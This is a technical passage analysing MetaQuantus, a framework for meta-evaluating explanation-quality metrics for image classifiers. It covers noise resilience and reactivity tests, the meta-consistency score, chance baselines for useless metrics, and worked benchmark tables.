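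Hedström and colleagues recognise that someone could exploit the definition by searching for the strongest perturbation that leaves the label unchanged. They also cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) on manipulating explanations with changes to the input that people cannot see. They do not consider this a practical concern, because such attacks would defeat the purpose of a tool for choosing reliable metrics. This is reasonable for researchers who test their own metrics in good faith. Random noise is also much less likely than a deliberate search to produce such a perturbation.

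The second row of the table is closest to the actual input test. Noise of 0.001 changes each contribution by at most 0.1%, and Sparseness stays at 0.300. In a linear model, noise this small barely changes the reasons, even though the definition doesn't guarantee that. Neural networks are less predictable. Many consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and a tiny change can move an image near the edge of one piece into the next. The derivatives may then change abruptly, as may any explanation that depends on them.

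Smaller noise leaves less room for the model's reasons to change, so failing the test is stronger evidence against the metric. But passing is less informative, because a metric that is steady under noise of 0.001 may be unsteady under the blur, compression or lighting changes that real photographs undergo. Testing at several noise strengths would show where a metric starts to fail.

Researchers could also measure how much the explanations change, for example by correlating each map with its perturbed version. This doesn't require knowing the right explanation. If the maps barely change but the scores change a lot, the metric is probably at fault. This check would miss the case where the bird network switches to relying on the wing but the attribution method keeps marking the beak.

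## Reactivity: responding when the prediction is destroyed

The reactivity test follows the same steps as the noise resilience test, but with noise strong enough to change the network's answer. A metric does well if it gives explanations worse scores under this noise. The test produces an intra-consistency (IAC) score and an inter-consistency (IEC) score, each between 0 and 1, though both work differently here.

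### Which perturbations count as disruptive

A perturbation is disruptive if

‖ŷ − y′‖ₚ > ε

where the symbols mean the same as in the definition of a minor perturbation. For a classifier, this means that the predicted class changes, so every perturbation is either minor or disruptive.

For images, Hedström and colleagues suggest adding a random number between 0 and 1 to every pixel. If black is 0 and white is 1, a black pixel can end up at any brightness, and pixels become 0.5 brighter on average. The noise range is 500 times wider than in the noise resilience test.

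For the network, they raise the spread of the random numbers that multiply the weights from 0.001 to 2.0. At the highest setting, a weight of 2 might become 5 or −3. About 31% of the weights change sign at that setting if the spread is a standard deviation, and 24% if it is a variance.

Strong noise may not change the predicted class of every image. A network guessing at random among ten digits would still repeat its original answer about a tenth of the time.

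The definition also covers tiny changes that cross the boundary between two classes. For example, if the toy linear model with weights 10, 9 and 1 receives the features 0.1, 1 and 0.01, its output is 10.01 and it answers "yes". If the first feature drops to 0.098, the output is 9.99 and the answer becomes "no". The true explanation has only moved from 1, 9, 0.01 to 0.98, 9, 0.01, so a good metric should not give a much worse score. Strong noise makes such cases less common.

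### How the two scores work

In the noise resilience test, a high p-value is good because it means that the scores have not shifted. Here a shift is the desired result, so Hedström and colleagues reverse the scale:

reversed IAC = 1 − (1/K) Σₖ d(q̂, q′ₖ)

As before, d is the p-value of a Wilcoxon test. A reversed IAC near 1 means that the scores shifted consistently.

The IEC no longer compares the ranks of attribution methods. For each image i and method j, it compares the score before the disruption with the average score after it:

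Uᵢⱼ = 1 if the new score is strictly worse than the old one, and 0 otherwise

IEC is the average of these values over all images and methods. "Worse" means lower for a metric like Sparseness and higher for one like Max-Sensitivity.

After the disruption, MetaQuantus still computes the explanation for the class that the network originally predicted. If the network first predicted "cat" and now predicts "truck", the new map shows the evidence for "cat". A map for "truck" could be a good explanation of the new prediction and so could deserve a high score.

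The following invented scores come from a metric where higher is better, for one attribution method and one perturbation:

| Image | Before | After | Change | Strictly worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | yes |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.70 | yes |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | no |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.40 | yes |

Four of the five scores get worse, so IEC is 0.8. The one score that rises changes the least, so the rank sum for rises is 1. Of the 32 possible patterns of signs, four are at least this lopsided, so the p-value is 4/32, or 0.125. The reversed IAC is therefore 0.875.

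If we swap the "before" and "after" columns, the metric gives better scores to four of the five explanations after the network's prediction is destroyed. IAC is still 0.875 because the Wilcoxon test treats rises and falls alike, but IEC drops to 0.2 because it measures whether the scores moved in the right direction.

Like the ordinary IAC, the reversed IAC ignores the size of a shift. In the input test on MNIST, the entropy metric has a perfect reversed IAC of 1.000, but its scores also shifted consistently under noise too faint to see. The perfect result therefore doesn't show that the metric distinguishes a destroyed prediction from an intact one.

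IEC counts an unchanged score as a failure, and a score that is already as bad as possible cannot get worse. If the Pointing-Game scores 30% of the original explanations as 0, its IEC therefore cannot exceed 0.70.

### Why the test does not look for changed rankings

Hedström and colleagues rejected the expectation that a disruption should scramble the ranking of attribution methods, because it could harm all the methods equally and nobody can rule this out in advance. If three methods score 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66, and each loses 0.5, their new scores are 0.26, 0.36 and 0.16. The metric has reacted strongly, but the ranking is the same.

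Comparing each score with its own earlier value avoids this problem, but it requires a reason to expect lower scores. Hedström and colleagues argue from an idealised case:

1. An ideal metric measures the true quality of an explanation.
2. On the intact network and image, each attribution method performs close to its best.
3. The scores after a disruption differ from the original ones.
4. Since they can't be much higher than the best, they must be lower.

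They add that a claim about any particular metric would need its own proof. They don't expect an IEC near 1, because real scores vary. The highest value in their benchmark is 0.863, for Pixel-Flipping on ImageNet with noisy weights.

### A perfect metric that fails

The third step is the weak one, because a correct score need not change when the prediction does. We saw this earlier when the toy linear model's features changed, and it also happens when noise is added to the weights. When all the features equal 1, the output is 20, the answer is "yes", and Input×Gradient gives the exact explanation 10, 9, 1.

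Now suppose that the noise multiplies the weights by −0.5, 1.2 and −2, all plausible draws at a spread of 2.0. The weights become −5, 10.8 and −2, the output falls to 3.8, and the answer flips to "no". Input×Gradient now gives −5, 10.8 and −2, again exactly what each feature contributes. Faithfulness Correlation is 1.00 both before and after the disruption.

This would happen with any weights, because weight times feature is always the exact contribution in a linear model. The scores before and after would be identical for every image, so the p-value would be 1 and the reversed IAC would be 0. No score would get strictly worse, so IEC would also be 0. The metric would therefore get the lowest possible result on both IAC and IEC despite being right every time.

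The same is true of Infidelity, another faithfulness metric. It treats an explanation φ as a prediction of how much the model's score s will change when someone subtracts a perturbation I from the input. Shanklin and colleagues give its formula:

INFD = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

For a linear model with weights w, the real change in the score is w·I. An explanation φ equal to the weights therefore predicts every change perfectly, so Infidelity is 0, its best possible value. Randomising the weights changes φ and w in the same way, so Infidelity stays at 0.

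The objection rests on the view that a faithful explanation should describe the model it explains, whether or not that model is any good. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) builds a test on this idea. If the explanations of two models name different top features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. The toy model and its broken version meet this requirement. The original model depends most on the first feature, which has a weight of 10 in that model and −5 in the broken one. The broken model depends most on the second feature, which has a weight of 10.8 in that model and 9 in the original. Both explanations are correct for their own models, although only the original model is useful.

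Real networks are not linear, but part of the argument still applies to them. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly randomised the layers of a digit classifier one after another and recomputed Integrated Gradients for the original label each time. The attributions still added up to approximately the difference between the randomised network's score for the image and its score for a black image. A correct total doesn't prove that each pixel's share is correct, so the attribution map may have become worse in other ways.

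### How far the replies go

One possible defence of the test is that it keeps the original class fixed. Once a network no longer predicts "cat", there may be little evidence for "cat" left, and the map may be scattered, so it is reasonable to expect worse scores from metrics that measure concentration or location. The defence is less persuasive for faithfulness, because the broken network still computes a score for "cat" from the pixels, and an explanation can describe that calculation accurately. In the linear example, the explanation is for the original answer, "yes", throughout.

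Another defence assumes that attribution methods start near their best, but this only implies that their scores cannot rise much. The scores will fall only if the methods also become less accurate on a broken network, and the exact method in the linear example doesn't. Many real methods only approximate what a network does, and their approximations may well get worse when the network's weights are noisy. A good faithfulness metric would then react, but the size of the reaction would depend on how the attribution methods fail.

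A more modest defence is that IEC is useful for comparing metrics even if the ideal value is unknown, since all the metrics score the same attribution methods under the same noise. This works for metrics that return steady or random numbers. It works less well between two responsive metrics, because one might get a lower IEC by correctly scoring some explanations of the broken network as still accurate.

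Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, call MetaQuantus an axiomatic approach because it sets conditions for a good metric and checks whether metrics meet them. The linear example shows that strict worsening isn't a safe axiom for faithfulness metrics. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues prefer cases where the right result is known in advance, though they admit that such cases can expose a bad metric but can't show that a metric will work on real networks.

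One could also require a metric to react only when the explanation's quality is known to have changed. *SIFT* (2026) does this for a different kind of explanation, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. It tests detectors that judge whether this reasoning is faithful to the model. When a change is meant to alter the true label, independent audits must confirm that the label has flipped from faithful to unfaithful or the reverse. The detector's verdict should then change in the same direction.

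Under that rule, the linear example would count as a preserving change, because the explanation is exact before and after, and Faithfulness Correlation's unchanged score of 1.00 would be correct. But the rule requires a known true label, which attribution maps of neural networks lack.

### The Model Parameter Randomisation Test

The reactivity test checks metrics by comparing the scores they give to explanations before and after disturbing a network's weights. It is easy to confuse with the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, which also disturbs the weights but compares the explanations themselves to check the attribution methods that produced them.

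Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made such checks popular with *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They found that networks with random weights produced explanations that looked much like those of trained networks and were also similar by numerical measures. They suggested that the lower layers dominate these explanations, and that a network's architecture strongly shapes what those layers represent, even without training.

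The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still includes publishing the result of at least one randomisation check, on either the model or the data.

It is reasonable to require an explanation to change when the weights do, but this doesn't mean that its quality score should change. The linear model shows the difference. Compare Input×Gradient with a faulty method that ignores the model and always returns 10, 9, 1:

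| After the weights become −5, 10.8, −2 | Input×Gradient | Faulty method |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | −5, 10.8, −2 | 10, 9, 1 |
| Correlation with the original explanation | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation Test | method does well | method does badly |
| Faithfulness Correlation, before and after | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.24 |
| Reactivity test | metric fails | metric passes |

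Faithfulness Correlation is correct in both columns, but it fails the reactivity test when the attribution method is exact and passes when the method is broken. A researcher who ran the test only with accurate attribution methods might therefore reject a good metric.

MetaQuantus adds noise to all the weights at once, which avoids one known weakness of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test. According to *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomising only the top layers can leave much of an explanation intact, because features from the untouched lower layers still pass through the network. The paper also proposes improved versions of the test. Hedström and colleagues include the Model Parameter Randomisation Test among the ten metrics they evaluate, and they add their noise to the network before running it.

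### When IEC is far below one half

If disruption moved a metric's scores up and down at random, about half of them would get worse and IEC would be about 0.5. IEC can be much lower either because the scores did not move, since ties count as failures, or because they consistently improved. The reversed IAC helps distinguish these cases because it is close to 0 when nothing moves and close to 1 when the scores shift in the same direction.

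Max-Sensitivity, one of the two robustness metrics, is the clearest case of a score that improves when the network is broken. On ImageNet with noisy weights, its IEC is 0.023 and its reversed IAC is 1.000. The score got worse in only about 14 of the 618 pairs of image and attribution method. In nearly all the others, the broken network's explanation scored as more stable than the trained network's. The other three datasets show the same pattern, with IEC between 0.004 and 0.080.

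A metric with an IEC of 0.5 can't distinguish the two networks by the direction of its scores. Max-Sensitivity can, but its scores go in the wrong direction if we read low values as a sign of a good explanation. Reversing the metric would raise its IEC to nearly 0.98, but it would also mean treating the most unstable explanations as the best.

Max-Sensitivity may still be measuring stability correctly here, since an explanation that contains little information can also be stable. As an extreme case, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) includes a proof that a method returning the same random map for every image and model perfectly satisfies the paper's stability requirement, because a small change to the image never changes the map. Heavy noise in the weights could have a milder version of this effect if it made the network's outputs hardly depend on the image. Max-Sensitivity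 would then correctly score the maps as stable, but their stability wouldn't show that they were good explanations.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues first tested Max-Sensitivity on the exact explanations of a decision tree, and it gave the expected perfect score of 0.000. They then replaced the explanations with random noise and expected a score of 1.0, but got 0.011. They concluded that Max-Sensitivity cannot recognise unstable explanations.

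That conclusion depends on what 0.011 means, since Max-Sensitivity has no fixed upper limit. The version Hedström and colleagues use divides the change in the explanation by the magnitude of the image. Two independent maps of standard normal noise differ by about 1.41 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and are typically about 128, the score would be 1.41/128, or 0.011. So the low value may come from the units of the image, even if the noise maps were completely different. Comparing the score with a real attribution method's score on the same images would test this better than comparing it with 1.0.

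Local Lipschitz Estimate, the other robustness metric, makes the ImageNet result harder to interpret. With the same weight noise, its IEC is 0.498 on ImageNet. On MNIST its IEC is 0.789, while Max-Sensitivity's is 0.011. If the network's explanations had simply become more stable, both metrics should have fallen. The two may differ because of how they sample input changes, or because of which direction the software is set to treat as worse.

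### Whether the weight noise reached the explanations

The MNIST results raise a more basic doubt about the model test. The average p-values from the two tests show how consistently each metric's scores shifted under weak and strong weight noise. For strong noise, the p-value is 1 minus the reversed IAC.

| Metric | Average p-value, weak noise (0.001) | Average p-value, strong noise (2.0) |
|---|---|---|
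| Sparseness | 0.929 | 0.947 |
| Entropy | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Pointing-Game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.940 | 0.929 |
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.485 | 0.000 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.361 | 0.000 |

The first four metrics use only the explanation and, in two cases, a mask. Their p-values are almost the same whether the noise is negligible or flips the sign of a quarter of the weights. Pixel-Flipping and Max-Sensitivity also run the network, and their p-values fall to 0 under strong noise.

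Equal p-values don't always mean equal changes, but the Pointing-Game's scores must have stayed the same on practically every image. Its IEC under strong noise is 0.000, so no score got worse, and its p-value of 1.000 rules out a consistent improvement. It is hard to see how a network with so many reversed weights could leave the top pixel on the same side of the mask every time, especially since strong noise in the images did change the scores. Hedström and colleagues attribute the weak reactivity of localisation metrics to large masks, but Sparseness and entropy use no mask.

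These four metrics may have shown low reactivity in the model test because they received maps that did not come from the noisy network. The published numbers aren't enough to confirm this, but anyone with the code could check by correlating the maps from before and after the strong noise. If the maps are nearly identical, we can't conclude anything about the metrics themselves from their low reactivity in this test.

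## The combined score, and what a useless metric would get

The noise resilience and reactivity tests together give each metric four scores. Hedström and colleagues combine them into a single number called meta-consistency (MC):

MC = (1/|m*|) m*ᵀm, where m = (IAC_NR, IAC_AR, IEC_NR, IEC_AR)

NR marks the scores from the noise resilience test and AR those from the reactivity test, with IAC_AR on its reversed scale. The vector m* represents a perfect metric and has four entries, all ones, so m*ᵀm is the sum of the four scores. The researchers say MC runs from 0 to 1, which is possible only if |m*| is the number of entries, 4. MC is therefore the average of the four scores.

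In the input test on ImageNet, Faithfulness Correlation has scores of 0.518, 0.550, 0.342 and 0.470. Its MC is their mean, 0.470. In the model test its MC is 0.490, and the average over the two tests is 0.480.

Hedström and colleagues say that a good metric should have an MC close to 1. Faithfulness Correlation's MC of 0.470 would be nearly halfway between useless and perfect only if a useless metric got 0.

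### Two deliberately bad metrics

To check their own tests, Hedström and colleagues built two metrics that ignore the explanation, the input and the model. The constant metric draws one set of random scores between 0 and 1 and returns the same set every time. The shifting metric draws new scores each time, using a different distribution after a perturbation. The average of its distribution is between −100,000 and −1 before the perturbation and between 0 and 1 afterwards, so the later scores are almost always higher.

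The researchers ran each metric five times. The last column below is the average of the four scores, a figure they do not report for these metrics.

| Metric and test | IAC_NR | IAC_AR | IEC_NR | IEC_AR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, both tests | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Shifting, input test | 0.015 | 0.983 | 0.248 | 0.000 | 0.312 |
| Shifting, model test | 0.014 | 0.973 | 0.248 | 0.000 | 0.309 |

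These are close to the values the researchers predicted. They expected 0.25 rather than 0 for the shifting metric's IEC_NR because, with L attribution methods, a method keeps its rank by chance in one case out of L. A value of 0.25 implies that they used four methods here.

The table shows why MetaQuantus needs both tests. The constant metric gets a perfect noise resilience score, so only the reactivity test shows that it is useless. The shifting metric does poorly on noise resilience but gets 0.98 on one of the two reactivity scores. Its other reactivity score is 0 only because the scores it assigns rise after a perturbation, which counts as an improvement. If we swapped the two distributions so that the assigned scores fell instead, both reactivity scores would be about 1, and only the noise resilience test would show that the metric is useless.

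### Reference values for useless metrics

The constant metric gets an MC of 0.5, which is higher than the 0.470 that Faithfulness Correlation gets on ImageNet. We can also calculate what other useless metrics would get.

Consider a metric that returns independent random numbers. Like the jumpy metric in the section on noise resilience, it has p-values that average 0.5, and so do the reversed ones. Each attribution method keeps its rank with probability 1/L, and half of the scores get worse after a disruption. The expected result is

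MC = (0.5 + 0.5 + 1/L + 0.5)/4

This is 0.458 for three methods, as in the ImageNet benchmark, and 0.417 for six, as in the other three benchmarks.

Useless metrics do so well because a metric that cannot tell negligible noise from destructive noise gets an MC of at least 0.25. Its scores shift in the same way under both, so the two tests produce the same average p-value, p. The noise resilience test counts it as p and the reactivity test counts it as 1 − p, so the two IAC scores always add up to 1. That sum contributes 0.25 to the MC, and the two IEC scores can only add to it. In the table above, the IAC scores add up to 1.000, 0.998 and 0.987.

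The next table applies this to five useless metrics for which higher scores are better. All the values are calculations.

| Scores returned | IAC_NR | IAC_AR | IEC_NR | IEC_AR | MC, 3 methods | MC, 6 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, higher after any change | 0 | 1 | 1/L | 0 | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| Independent random numbers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/L | 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.417 |
| The same every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
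| Random, lower after any change | 0 | 1 | 1/L | 1 | 0.583 | 0.542 |
| Fixed, minus a little after any change | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

We should therefore compare an MC with about 0.5 rather than 0. A metric that scores below 0.5 does worse on average than one that returns the same scores whatever happens. An MC slightly above 0.5 is only weak evidence that a metric is useful.

A simple metric could behave much like the last row. It could give each attribution method a fixed score, whatever the method's map looks like, and subtract the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the image. Most of an MNIST image is blank, so even faint noise increases that difference on practically every image. The score would fall slightly under slight noise and a lot under strong noise, and the ranking of the methods would never change. The metric's MC in the input test would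 be about 0.75, while the best of the ten real metrics in that test, Max-Sensitivity, gets 0.754.

A metric that added the network's certainty to a fixed score for each method could do even better than the earlier example, which returns only the certainty. Its two reactivity scores would be close to 1, and its ranking of the methods would never change. Slight noise would move the certainty up or down, giving an IAC_NR of up to about 0.5. Its MC could therefore reach about 0.875, compared with a highest MC of 0.873 in the benchmarks.

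A sound metric is also unlikely to score much above 0.875, because its expected IAC_NR is 0.5 too if slight noise moves its scores randomly in both directions. For most metrics, the useful part of the scale therefore runs from a little under 0.5 to a little under 0.9.

### Reading a real score against chance

Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet is very close to the random metric, both overall and on each of the four scores:

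| | Input test | Model test | Random numbers, 3 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAC_NR | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| IAC_AR | 0.550 | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| IEC_NR | 0.342 | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| IEC_AR | 0.470 | 0.546 | 0.500 |
| MC | 0.470 | 0.490 | 0.458 |

The difference in MC is 0.012 in the input test, while the standard deviation that Hedström and colleagues report for this MC is 0.078. The tests therefore cannot distinguish Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet from a random number generator. Its scores may still contain information, because the randomness built into the metric may hide real differences between explanations when there is only one score per image. Averaged over many images, the scores might separate good attribution methods from bad ones.

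On MNIST, the same metric's MC in the input test is 0.537. The raw gain over ImageNet is only 0.067, but MNIST has six attribution methods, so the random metric would get 0.417 there instead of 0.458. We can correct for this by calculating how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score a metric covers:

corrected MC = (MC − chance)/(1 − chance)

This gives 0.02 for ImageNet and 0.21 for MNIST. Statisticians use the same correction when they measure agreement between two raters, because the raters would agree on some cases even if both were guessing.

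In the model test on MNIST, the Pointing-Game gets the same scores as the constant metric (1, 0, 1 and 0), and so the same MC of 0.500. The entropy metric also gets an MC of 0.500 there, from scores of 0.167, 0.833, 1.000 and 0.000. As the previous section explained, the strong noise in the weights may never have reached the maps that these metrics scored. Whatever the cause, neither metric showed any useful reaction in this test, even though 0.500 is halfway up the scale.

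### Averaging p-values with agreement rates

MC gives equal weight to IEC, which is a share of cases, and IAC, which is an average p-value that also depends on the number of images.

The number of images can therefore change MC by itself. In the earlier example of a metric whose scores shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, the expected p-value falls from 0.43 with 50 images to 0.03 with 1,024. If the other three scores stay the same, the larger sample lowers the metric's MC by 0.10. This drop is larger than the 0.074 difference between the two complexity metrics, Sparseness and entropy, in the overall ImageNet results.

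Because IAC ignores the direction of a shift, it can also raise the MC of a metric that reacts the wrong way. Max-Sensitivity, which mostly gave better scores to the broken network's explanations, has an MC of 0.600 in the model test on ImageNet. Its IAC of 1.000 contributes 0.25 to that, even though the shift is in the wrong direction. If a consistent shift in the wrong direction counted as 0, its MC would be 0.350. Local Lipschitz Estimate, whose scores got worse about half the time, has a slightly lower MC of 0.594 in the same test.

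Averaging also lets a metric make up for failing one test by doing well on the other, which is an odd choice for a tool meant to detect failures. The constant metric gets 0.5 because it fails one test completely and passes the other perfectly. One alternative is to report the lower of the average noise resilience score and the average reactivity score, which would give the constant metric 0. The random metric would still get 0.417 with three attribution methods, so the score would still need a correction for chance.

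Hedström and colleagues publish all four scores next to MC and draw them as the corners of a shape, which makes uneven scores easy to spot. Someone choosing a metric should look at the four scores before MC.

### Dependence on the choice of attribution methods

MC also depends on which attribution methods a researcher includes, though it changed little when Hedström and colleagues tried different sets of two to four methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the digits pasted onto photographs. Within each family of metrics, the error bars of the two metrics generally did not overlap, so changing the set rarely changed which metric did better.

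Some influence from the number of methods is unavoidable, because the chance of keeping a rank depends on it. By the formula above, a random metric's MC falls from 0.500 with two methods to 0.458 with three and 0.438 with four. A metric that always keeps its ranking would lose nothing. Adding methods therefore widens the gap between metrics with steady and unsteady rankings, even if the metrics themselves have not changed.

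Faithfulness Correlation has an IEC_NR of 0.342 on ImageNet, where chance is 0.333, and 0.190 on MNIST, where chance is 0.167. Its rankings are barely steadier than chance on both datasets, and the lower MNIST score reflects the lower chance level there rather than a large drop in steadiness.

The check did not include ImageNet, where the benchmark used only Saliency, Input×Gradient and GradientSHAP. All three rely on gradients, and Saliency and Input×Gradient use the same one, which Input×Gradient multiplies by the pixel values. If the methods' maps are similar, slight noise can easily swap their ranks. A set that included Occlusion or GradCAM might produce a steadier ranking. The software lets users choose their own attribution methods, so anyone comparing a new metric with the published scores has to use the same set.

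### Tuning a metric by its MC

Many metrics have settings that researchers can't choose by checking which one gives the right answer. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 metrics and found that changing one such setting, the baseline, significantly changed their values. Hedström and colleagues suggest picking the setting with the highest MC instead.

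They tried this with Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet. They combined three ways of replacing pixels (black, random values or the mean) with four subset sizes (28, 52, 102 and 128 features), which gives 12 settings. They ran the tests three times for each setting, with K = 3. Replacing 102 features with the mean gave the highest MC with little variation between runs, so they recommend that setting. Their own benchmark had used random values.

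MC differed little across the 12 settings. Hedström and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, which found that settings strongly affect the results of faithfulness metrics. The two findings are compatible, because MC measures how steady and reactive a metric is under one setting and does not compare the rankings that different settings produce. Two settings can have the same MC and still rank the attribution methods in opposite orders.

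Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) give an example of such a reversal on MNIST in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They scored three attribution methods with a faithfulness metric, once replacing pixels with random noise and once blurring them. Lower scores are better. Kernel SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by hiding different combinations of features.

| Method | Random noise | Blurring |
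|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 (third) | 19.31 (first) |
| Saliency | 20.23 (first) | 22.96 (second) |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 (second) | 24.87 (third) |

Both settings are common, and each might keep its own order under slight noise. MC would then give no reason to prefer either. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a researcher could search the accepted settings for one that favours a particular attribution method. If a dozen settings have nearly the same MC, the researcher could pick any of them and still claim that it passed a reliability test.

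The narrow range of subset sizes may explain why the 12 settings behaved so similarly. The benchmark's network, ResNet-18, usually takes images of 224 × 224 (50,176) pixels, and even the largest subset covers about 0.3% of them. Replacing so few pixels will often barely change the network's output, whatever their new values are.

When the differences are small, luck can also decide which setting scores best. Suppose all 12 settings are equally good and a single run varies with a standard deviation of 0.078, the figure for Faithfulness Correlation in the benchmark. An average of three runs then has a standard deviation of 0.045, and the best of the 12 averages would on average be about 0.07 too high by chance alone. A researcher who tunes a metric this way should test the winning setting again on new images.

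With more freedom to choose settings, tuning could reward the wrong behaviour, most clearly by selecting a setting that stops the metric from working. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that black is a poor replacement for images with a black background, because the network's output may not change. If it never changed, Faithfulness Correlation would have nothing to correlate. If the software then returned 0 and broke ties the same way each time, the metric would be constant and have an MC of 0.5. Tuning would select this setting over the one that scored 0.470 on ImageNet.

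Tuning could also favour a setting that gives worse scores to correct explanations of a broken network, since the reactivity test requires scores to fall even when the explanation is still exact, as in the linear model. It could also favour replacements that produce very unnatural images. If the network reacts strongly and consistently to such images, the metric's scores may be steady but reveal little about the explanation.

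It would be safer to use MC only to discard settings that do no better than a useless metric, and then compare the attribution methods under all the remaining settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose something similar for the comparison. Their Mean Resilience Rank compares methods by their ranks across many settings, which makes it harder to get a particular result by choosing one setting.

Researchers have also used MC to judge changes to a metric's formula. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) scores an explanation, scores it again with its attributions in reverse order, and subtracts the second score from the first. The paper reports that this makes existing metrics more reliable, citing MC as part of the evidence. The subtraction also removes one way of getting a high MC without using the explanation. The network's certainty and the brightness difference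 between neighbouring pixels are the same for both versions of an explanation, so they cancel out. The useless metrics that got 0.75 and up to 0.875 would then return the same scores every time, and their MC would drop to 0.5.

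## What the tests found about existing metrics

Hedström and colleagues applied their tests to the ten metrics on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, digits pasted onto photographs, and ImageNet, with five perturbations and three runs each. They trained one LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST (98.14% accuracy) and another on Fashion-MNIST (87.44%). They trained a larger ResNet-9 on the pasted digits (98.09%) and used a pretrained ResNet-18 for ImageNet.

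Before scoring, each map was divided by the square root of its average squared attribution, so that maps from different attribution methods have comparable magnitudes. This matters only for the two robustness metrics, since the other eight give a map the same score if every attribution doubles.

### Results on ImageNet

The table lists the MC from the input test, the MC from the model test and their average. The last column corrects the average for the chance level, which is 0.458 with three attribution methods. Two useless metrics appear for comparison.

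| Metric | Family | Input test | Model test | Average MC | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | Faithfulness | 0.623 | 0.774 | 0.698 | 0.44 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation Test | Randomisation | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.697 | 0.44 |
| Sparseness | Complexity | 0.697 | 0.575 | 0.636 | 0.33 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Robustness | 0.635 | 0.594 | 0.615 | 0.29 |
| Max-Sensitivity | Robustness | 0.621 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.28 |
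| Random Logit | Randomisation | 0.644 | 0.564 | 0.604 | 0.27 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Localisation | 0.619 | 0.541 | 0.580 | 0.22 |
| Entropy | Complexity | 0.590 | 0.534 | 0.562 | 0.19 |
| Pointing-Game | Localisation | 0.591 | 0.483 | 0.537 | 0.15 |
| *Same scores every time* | | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.08 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Faithfulness | 0.470 | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.04 |
| *Random numbers* | | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.00 |

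Nine of the ten metrics do better than a metric that never changes its scores, most by a modest margin. The exception is Faithfulness Correlation, whose scores on these images are hard to tell from random numbers. All ten average below 0.75, which a metric could get by giving each attribution method a fixed score and lowering it slightly after any change.

The order in the middle of the table means little, because only 0.074 separates Sparseness in third place from entropy in eighth, while the standard deviations of the averages run from 0.032 to 0.095. Some of the underlying scores are much less stable. In the input test, Local Lipschitz Estimate has a reversed IAC of 0.630 with a standard deviation of 0.561. If that is the standard deviation over the three runs, it is close to the largest possible for three numbers between 0 and 1, so the metric probably scored nearly 0 in one run and nearly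 1 in the other two.

Pixel-Flipping ranked first because of the model test, where its scores got worse in 86.3% of cases after strong noise was added to the network's weights. Part of this change may come from the network rather than the maps, because Pixel-Flipping measures the area under the curve of the network's score for the original class, and heavy noise in the weights changes that score whatever the map looks like. It is also puzzling that the scores got worse. If the network's score for the original class collapsed, the area would shrink, and a smaller area counts as better. Either the network's score usually rose, which is possible with weights this noisy, or the software compared the areas the wrong way round.

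### Differences between datasets

Hedström and colleagues use MC to recommend one metric from each family. They describe the results as generally consistent across datasets, but more variable for the localisation and randomisation families. The next table gives the better metric of each pair and its lead in average MC.

| Family | ImageNet | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Pasted digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
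| Faithfulness | Pixel-Flipping, 0.218 | Pixel-Flipping, 0.086 | Pixel-Flipping, 0.081 | Pixel-Flipping, 0.042 |
| Complexity | Sparseness, 0.074 | Sparseness, 0.037 | Sparseness, 0.020 | Sparseness, 0.075 |
| Robustness | Lipschitz, 0.005 | Lipschitz, 0.092 | Lipschitz, 0.071 | Lipschitz, 0.060 |
| Randomisation | Parameter test, 0.093 | Random Logit, 0.083 | Random Logit, 0.119 | Random Logit, 0.056 |
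| Localisation | Mass Accuracy, 0.043 | Pointing-Game, 0.034 | Pointing-Game, 0.045 | – |

Two of the published averages do not match their component scores. Pixel-Flipping's average on Fashion-MNIST is given as 0.530, the same as Faithfulness Correlation's, but its two MC scores are 0.573 and 0.649. These average 0.611, which the table uses instead. Relevance Mass Accuracy's input-test scores on the pasted digits do not average to the MC printed beside them, so the last cell is empty.

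In three families of metrics, the same metric scores best on every dataset, although its lead in the robustness family is negligible on ImageNet. In the randomisation and localisation families, the metric that scores best on ImageNet scores worse than the other on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so testing on small images would lead a researcher to choose a different metric than testing on photographs. The benchmark cannot show why, because the network and the set of attribution methods also changed between those datasets.

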